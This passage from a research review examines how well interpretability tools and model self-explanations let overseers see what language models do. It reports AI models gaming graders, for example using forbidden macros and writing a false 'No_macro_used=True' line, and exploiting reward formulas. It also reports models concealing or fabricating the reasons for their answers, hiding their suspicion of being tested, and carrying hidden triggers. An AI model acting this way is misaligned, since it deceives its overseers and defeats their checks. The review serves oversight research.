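These are rough estimates. Each expert placed only five to nine entries in these two categories by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 entries, which one of them labeled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the 0.36 scored by fixed rules that used no human judgment. The experts agreed more closely on the share of entries with no coherent pattern, which they put at 43% to 46%. An overseer can see that such an entry lacks a good label, but an incomplete label is harder to notice because it looks like a good one.

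### Circuits that miss a rarely used pathway

Circuits add the connections between components, so researchers can ask whether a circuit accounts for a whole behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set an influential standard in *Interpretability in the Wild* with a small grammar task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, to explain how GPT-2 small does this. Some of the heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others stop the model from repeating "John".

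Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F is the average amount by which the output favours the right name over the wrong one, and C∖K means the circuit after ablating a set of heads K. Wang and colleagues used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the model. This is a sufficiency test.
- Completeness: F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the same damage has the same effect on both.
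- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well clearly changes the circuit's score.

The completeness test is stricter than the sufficiency test because it can expose backup routes. For example, if logging is off and a researcher ablates the code reviewer's pathway for test results, the model still approves a change, but a circuit containing only that pathway rejects it. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can check only a sample. In GPT-2 small, the tests supported the circuit but also showed that it was missing something.

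All three criteria use averages over a chosen set of prompts. If logging is on in every prompt, the logging pathway does nothing, and a circuit without it passes every version of the completeness test. If the prompts instead follow the reviewer's normal mix, logging is off in 0.1% of them. With the test pathway ablated, the model then approves 0.1% of changes and the circuit approves none, a difference that is easy to dismiss as noise. Minimality makes the omission more likely by favouring smaller circuits.

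Errors can also cancel out in an average. A circuit that favours the right name too strongly on half the prompts and too weakly on the other half can have exactly the right F. F also gives little information about failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small gets the name right on only about 80% of prompts, so a good account of how it succeeds may not explain why it fails on the rest.

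Testing a circuit on varied prompts helps reveal what it leaves out. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits found on one version of a task on other versions, for example with the names in a different order, filler text or a third person. The same circuit gets quite different faithfulness scores on different versions.

Attribution graphs, the circuits in Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, avoid averaging because each one explains a single prompt. The researchers replace the model's feed-forward parts with dictionary features. These features don't reproduce those parts exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as an error node at each layer and token. With these nodes, the graph accounts for the model's actual output on that prompt. But an error node has no label and no incoming arrows, so a reader can see that it influenced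 the output but not what it represents or where it came from.

Error nodes make a graph more transparent than a bare list of active entries, because a reader can see when much of the influence comes from them and distrust the graph. However, a small error node can still contain the decisive feature, and a pathway that is inactive on the prompt does not appear at all, even in the error nodes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can miss the reason for a behaviour if it lies in how those patterns formed. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

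### What an incomplete dictionary can still find

Defenders of SAEs can accept nearly all of this. Peng, Movva and colleagues titled their 2025 paper "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). On this view, an incomplete dictionary is still useful as long as it sometimes contains a concept that nobody thought to look for and that other methods can then confirm.

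Lindsey and colleagues discovered that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, even though their dictionary was incomplete and their graph contained error nodes. They had expected the model to write the second line of a couplet word by word and find a rhyme at the end, but dictionary features suggested that it chose the rhyming word in advance. When they suppressed or replaced the planned word, the model often wrote a line that led to a different ending. The gaps in the dictionary and graph do not undermine the discovery, because the evidence for it came from this intervention.

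The same reasoning applies when an overseer finds evidence of a problem. If an entry for deception is active during a routine task and ablating it changes the model's behaviour, the overseer has a serious lead, even if the dictionary has missed other features. Delisle and Tan's results are a reason to first check that the entry also appears in a second dictionary.

Additional dictionaries may also reveal features that the first one lacked. Delisle and Tan cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. But all the dictionaries would minimise the same kind of loss, so a feature present on one token in a million would probably be missing from all of them. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text instead of choosing from a fixed list, might be able to name such a feature.

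## Text descriptions of activations and what reconstruction does not guarantee

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can in principle name any concept that English can express, but researchers train it, like an SAE, to reconstruct activations. A description can allow accurate reconstruction even if it contains false statements or omits the cause an overseer needs to know.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

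Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. The first is the target model, whose weights stay fixed. They want to explain its activations at a single layer, typically about two-thirds of the way up. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets describing it. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets and must produce the original activation.

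At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on activations in place of words. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on examples, a step called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target model's activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Although the summaries are only Opus's guesses from the text, training on them already gives a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4.

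Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, z a description of it, and ĥ(z) the reconstruction. The main stage of training minimises

loss = average of |h − ĥ(z)|²

Each step updates both copies. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ(z) closer to h. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning with −|h − ĥ(z)|² as its reward, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. This training raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

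The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the description is true. If an accurate description leaves an error of 0.30 and one with an invented quotation leaves 0.28, training rewards the second more. The text doesn't have to make sense either. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while variance explained increased.

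Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one natural language autoencoder (NLA) a normal warm start and another a warm start on implausible descriptions. After full training, the two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's rate was 21% before reinforcement learning.

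The loss doesn't require descriptions to be complete either. As with an SAE, omitting a feature raises the loss only by the reconstruction error that mentioning it would have removed, whatever the feature makes the model do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives an example of a description that includes both the words an activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model's decision to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, adding the decision doesn't reduce the loss, even though it is the part that would explain the model's behaviour.

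### Unspoken suspicions about tests and graders

NLAs have nevertheless produced useful leads. To estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A grading model counted a transcript as showing awareness if it found any reference to a test or benchmark in these descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

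Anthropic reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The researchers also applied the method to 50 transcripts from the company's own use of its coding assistant. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and they treated that rate as a rough noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tried, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

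Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed in situations where its suspicion should change. One check was the comparison between evaluations and real use. For another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

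They also computed a vector for being tested by comparing a prompt that tells the model it is being tested with a similar prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector to the model's activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that these results show only that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. The rate would change in the same way if the activations represented benchmark formatting or the artificiality of a prompt, even if the model had no belief about being tested. This objection seems right, especially for the steering result, where the verbalizer may only be reporting the concept of testing that the researchers had just added.

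An overseer can still compare the rates to find out which evaluations look most artificial to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this relative reading because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

The NLA also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail test, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text. Sampling explains part of this. If the passage about a test makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens have only a 39% chance of including any of it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the written suspicion, it was missing from those descriptions too. Describing every token would solve the sampling problem, but it is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens because the verbalizer writes about 500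 tokens for each activation.

In another case, the descriptions suggested a motive for cheating. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The macro and the false label are visible in the script, so only the evidence about the motive depends on the NLA.

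Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for unspoken reasoning about rewards in a different model and a much simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, and turned the edit into a steering vector, as they had done with "rabbit" and "mouse". Adding this vector at that one token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and it worked better than a random vector.

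This is good evidence that the description had picked out something that affected the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had a belief about its reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the vector may instead have acted like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface. None of this confirms what Mythos Preview was thinking about its macro.

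In a third case, a separate method gave the descriptions firmer support. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then reused it. An attribution graph, which relies on dictionary features rather than the NLA, also showed the model computing an answer ending in 91 before the tool call and giving it more weight than the tool's result.

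### Which claims in a description to believe

A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false or unsupported by what is being explained. To study these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, then had another model split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

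The descriptions' claims about themes were true more often than their claims about names, quotations and other details, and false claims usually had some connection to the text. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These patterns were found in claims about the input text and may not hold for claims about a model's plans or beliefs, which an overseer can't check by reading the text.

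In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common confabulation is in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description from an NLA for one of these models gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

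Yet the descriptions clearly contained information, since a judge who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The confabulation figures may also understate how well the NLAs describe the models, because a true claim about a model's plans could count as unsupported if the text didn't support it.

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the standard method and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs. The two studies used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

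Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. This is a sensible way to avoid false claims, but it can also lead a reader to dismiss a real cause that is active only briefly. In the case of the rigged tool, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They may well be right, but a reader who ignores claims that appear only once would also miss a real intention to deceive that appeared only when the model wrote its answer.

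### Recognising an activation without knowing what is true of it

Denamganaï tested whether an NLA can help someone choose between a true account of an activation and a false one. The experiment used 40 conversations and a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It scored each account by passing it through the reconstructor and measuring how closely the result matched the actual activation. This test favors the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer, and a human overseer cannot compare a description with the activation directly.

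The first part compared each conversation's own description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The conversation's own description won all 320 comparisons. The second part compared it with copies in which another model had made one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of the time. This result covers the 35 conversations with usable false copies, and its 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

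The false claims added little error to the reconstructions on average. The reconstructions were already about 22 degrees from the true activations before the descriptions were changed.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, with every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Replaced with the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore scored worse with the reconstructor than a false one in nearly the same words. This happens because training rewards the verbalizer for how well its description recovers one activation and never requires it to rule out a false account of that activation.

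Rewording tests count against another possible explanation, that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which words no longer carried their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions and found that the typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for another conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording descriptions or translating them into French did little damage to the reconstruction.

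However, the verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes for which the correct description was always known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer used some false wording to pass information to its reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording.

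The experiment also tested 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA by changing each to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the result is consistent with the weak response to false claims that Denamganaï found.

Denamganaï's 60.2% comes from one NLA and a small sample, and it depends on the assumption that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support most claims from a released NLA for the same model. If half of the altered claims were false before they were altered, and the reconstructor could only guess on those, an overall score of 60.2% would mean about 70% on the rest. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well the NLA distinguishes true descriptions from false ones.

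Denamganaï also tested only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation, so the reconstructor might do better or worse on claims about what the model intended. For now, an overseer should not treat a good reconstruction score as evidence for any particular claim in a description.

### Why useful information goes missing

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied what descriptions omit. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them on questions that resemble those in a safety audit. Every score improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, some kept rising, some stayed level and some fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might omit useful information.

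A description may omit information because the activation doesn't contain it. In one test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, and then a question with the square next to a wrong answer. The researchers removed the misleading square to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake. They then asked a judge to determine the same thing from a description of the activation at the square. The judge's score did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped.

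Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This fits a separate finding that NLAs did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If so, overseers could miss dangerous behaviour even with a perfect description of a model's activations. For example, when the model described earlier writes secure code in 2023, its activations may represent the year but not that it would insert vulnerabilities in 2024.

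Descriptions can also omit information that is present in an activation if it does little to help reconstruction. In one test, the model answered mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and a judge checked whether the descriptions named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Another test used prose passages written between 1700 and 1920 and checked whether the descriptions revealed each passage's period. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

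The verbalizer had therefore learned to include this information and later included it less often. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content more useful for reconstruction replaced it. Suppose a description has room for one more phrase. If quoting the last few words of the text would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.02 and naming the mathematical method would reduce it by 0.001, the verbalizer gets a larger reward for the quotation. An auditor who chose the version of the verbalizer with the best reconstruction score could easily get one that reveals less about how the model solved the problem.

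A standard NLA reads and reconstructs only one layer, so its explanations can also omit information in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a planted motive, access to an NLA raised an auditing agent's success rate from under 3% to 12–15%, but NLAs for a later layer did not mention the concept central to the motive.

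The remaining possibility is that training for reconstruction rewards including the information in the description, but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to do so. Scores for revealing secret words, and for naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, kept rising for most of training. Longer training might raise these scores further, but it could also make the descriptions worse at naming mathematical methods, and no single stopping point was best for every question.

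Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more speculative concern that a model may use information it cannot put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They don't know how much this limits NLAs.

### Attempts to make descriptions more reliable

The most direct way to reduce false claims is to penalise them. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy, using a language model to check each description against the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague, so an overseer would get omissions in place of false claims. For a page of music tags, the standard NLA described an indie music blog in Washington, while the one trained with the accuracy reward described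 a "music listing involving release or artist context".

Using the accuracy reward for only the last 50 rounds worked much better. The share of true claims rose substantially, and vagueness increased only slightly. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the activations. But the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. The researchers told it to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not directly teach the NLA to get those claims right.

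Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, which helped it detect both secret words and added concepts in early layers. Adding a summary of the activations at earlier tokens improved its score on historical periods. Together with the short accuracy training, these changes beat the standard NLA on most tests. They did not help the judge tell whether a misleading hint had caused the model's answer.

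Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task, because even a perfect reconstructor can give no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities. But the reconstructor has to produce a single direction of length 1, and its lowest possible average error is

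2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of all the activations compatible with the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero. All four directions also cancel out, so the error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it predict the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description saying that the activation is horizontal is enough to show that it points right. With this method, the verbalizer gets a reward for that description.

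Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. The prediction score in the table measures how well a judge could tell from the description whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification (100 is perfect).

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Prediction score, standard NLA | Prediction score, Flow-NLA |
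|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points without a consistent loss of useful information. However, most of its claims remained unsupported, and its reward still doesn't require them to be true. Lek and colleagues also caution that the setups differed in other ways, so the new objective may not account for the whole improvement.

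Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. A developer chooses some content that should stay readable, such as whether certain words are present in the text, and adds simple predictors that try to read this content from the model's activations. The model then trains on

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the readable content matters. This encourages the model to store the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can find. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs trained on these models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

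The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained on real text. In a version with 64 chosen words, a newly trained probe ranked texts that contained a word above texts that didn't 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% without RECAP. Any loss in language-modelling performance was too small to distinguish from zero. But a new verbalizer still stated the chosen content truthfully only 44–46% of the time, which means that much of the benefit came from having a probe to check the verbalizer's statements against.

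This check also worked when an adversary edited false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP and 51% of the time without it. But a developer has to choose the readable content in advance, so RECAP doesn't help with a cause nobody has thought of.

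## What models leave out when they explain themselves

Most of the explanations that overseers and users see come from the model itself, not from an NLA or any other tool.

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, can help cause its answer because the model reads the trace while writing the answer, but an explanation written afterward can't affect that answer. Suppose the code reviewer approves failing code because logging is off. Its trace might include "logging is off, so approve", while its reply to the developer praises the documentation. Or the trace might go through the code line by line without mentioning logging.

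*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* points out that some providers release only a summary of a model's reasoning trace. The summary may drop the hesitations and changes of mind that would have shown overseers how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

If the documentation played no part in the approval, the reply that praises it is false. But a reply can also omit the logging setting and still contain only true statements. To measure such omissions, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it.

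### Planting a hint

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

disclosure rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint / all switched answers

The hint probably caused the switch, but we can't be sure, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If 20% of answers switch to the hinted option, but 5% of all answers would have switched without the hint, then a quarter of the switches had nothing to do with it. A model that mentioned the hint every time it changed the answer would score only 75%.

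Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. They biased prompts towards wrong answers, for instance by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. The biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason before answering. When they used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

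*Chain-of-Thought Oversight* reports a newer version with 398 questions and DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model. One question asked what Pope Urban II's remarks on Jerusalem were about. The model correctly chose pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when the prompt added that a Stanford professor endorsed that option. Across all the questions, the model chose the expert-endorsed option 112 times, including 48 times when it had been right without the hint. In the cases the researchers selected for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert.

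The models and hints differ too much to treat this as an improvement on the 2025 figures. A trace can also mention a hint without explaining how much it mattered. For example, it can list the professor's view as one of several considerations when that view decided the answer.

### Putting a reason into the trace

In a hint experiment, the cause is in the prompt, and the reasoning trace may never have recorded it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cause in the trace itself. They used 50 requests for five-item lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists.

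The researchers inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

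They took 100 samples for each request, model and type of reason. Without an inserted sentence, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
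| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The trace clearly affected the answers, but on average the models disclosed the extreme reasons only 8% of the time and the plausible ones 40% of the time.

Hao and colleagues divide the other replies into fabricated ones, which give a specific but different reason, and evasive ones, which give no clear reason. An evasive reply might be that there are many great scientists to choose from. They describe fabrication as the usual pattern but report only the disclosure rate, so it is unclear how often each type occurs. Those figures would be useful because an overseer can test a false reason but can do little with a vague one.

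The reported disclosure rates may also be too low. In one place the paper describes asking the follow-up question only when the item had disappeared from the list, and in another it describes asking after every insertion. If the question followed every insertion, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain the absence of an item that was in its list. Only 56.4% of its lists changed after a plausible reason, so its disclosure rate for those lists could be as high as 35.3/56.4, or 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons to at most 7%, which is still low.

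The plausible reasons are better evidence about everyday explanations than the extreme ones. Developers train models not to produce hateful text, so a model may avoid repeating a hateful sentence because of that training alone. The three models differ widely on the plausible reasons.

Hao and colleagues also print two conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein off a list and then had to explain why. In the first, the trace before its explanation includes "I can't reveal that irrational bias", but the reply gives an academic reason about which decades the list was meant to cover. In the second, the trace before its explanation doesn't mention hating humans and calls the omission "intentionally provocative". An overseer who read only the traces before the explanations would notice the concealment in the first conversation and probably miss it in the second. In both, the model's instructions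 said that its thinking was private, which may have encouraged it to hide things.

The researchers also looked for signs of deception in Qwen3-8B's activations. During the explanations, the activations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, at up to 0.56. This is weak evidence of a motive, since the analysis doesn't compare these explanations with ones that disclosed the real reason.

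### When a model names its top three reasons

Many companies ask a model to give its main reasons along with a decision. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those reasons are the ones that matter most. The paper counts eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

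In one task, the model matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages of different types, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. The model had to cite the three factors that most influenced its decision. For every factor, the researchers then measured

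necessity = share of runs in which changing the factor changed the decision

sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping only that factor preserved the decision

The pool of advisors and the ordinary request stayed in place throughout. The table shows how well the order in which models cited their three factors matched the measured scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It also shows how often an uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one.

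| Task | Measure | Agreement in order | Uncited factor scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | Necessity | 0.349 | 57.6% |
| Choosing an advisor | Sufficiency | 0.354 | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt | Necessity | 0.431 | 25.8% |
| Rating a prompt | Sufficiency | 0.580 | 8.9% |

The advisor figures look worse than they are because they compare the highest-scoring of 15 uncited factors with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones. With only three runs behind each score, chance alone would often favour an uncited factor in this comparison. On average, the three cited factors had a necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 of the three strongest uncited ones. An operator can learn something from the cited reasons but can't assume they include the most influential factor.

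The prompt figures, by contrast, look better than they are, because if a prompt contains only three risks, for example, a model that cites all three has none left to omit.

Prompt rating also produced the most worrying mismatch. When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt (text meant to bypass a model's safety training), the models cited it more often than any other type of risk. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating by both measures. Someone who read a few hundred of these explanations would conclude that jailbreak attempts affected the ratings most, and might work on the wrong filter. Pawar and colleagues suggest that models may cite whichever risk seems broadest or most critical.

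Removing one factor at a time can underrate a cause when another factor can produce the same result, as it did with the code reviewer. But that can't fully explain the mismatch, because jailbreak attempts also scored lower on sufficiency, which tests each risk without the others.

More reasoning helped models choose better factors. In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 omitted a factor with higher sufficiency in 76% of its explanations with no reasoning, but in only 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

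The models had to choose their reasons from a fixed list, which made their answers much more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. But the study can't detect a cause that isn't on the list. If a model tended to pick whichever advisor came first, it couldn't have reported that as a reason, because the list contained only 18 facts about the client.

### Causes a model may not be able to report

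A model may also omit a cause because the part of the network that produces its explanations has no access to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude models, bears directly on this possibility. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers compute

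J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later token. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens ranked "Soccer" high just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens's word directions captured and the remainder. The first part held only about 6–7% of the variance, but swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping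 the remainder.

So most of a concept's representation has little direct effect on what the model reports, but it can still affect what the model does. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of its representation that the lens identifies. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

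A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires some estimate of how many characters fit. No numbers appeared on the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

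These results suggest that if the model were asked why it broke a line where it did, its answer could come from a different representation than the one that controlled the break. The researchers didn't ask it. If a safety-relevant feature worked this way, a model could leave it out of an explanation without trying to hide it, and training the model to be more honest might not help.

The evidence is more reassuring about deliberate plans. Researchers gave the model questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the part of the representation that the model could report changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time, or 6% when the reportable part was held fixed. Harmful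 plans that take several steps may therefore tend to pass through representations that the model could put into words.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its designers consider it an approximation. The NLA evidence suggests that models also don't always write what they could report, since they sometimes suspect they are being tested but don't mention it.

### Why a monitor's success is not evidence of faithfulness

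Overseers don't always need a faithful explanation, because a monitor that reads traces can catch misbehaviour even if the traces leave out much of what happened in the network. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* calls a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. The paper argues that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence, and supports this with two experiments.

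In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B checked code for security flaws. When the researchers ablated a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Ablating random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the step written in the model's reasoning trace contributed to its answer, although the margin is small.

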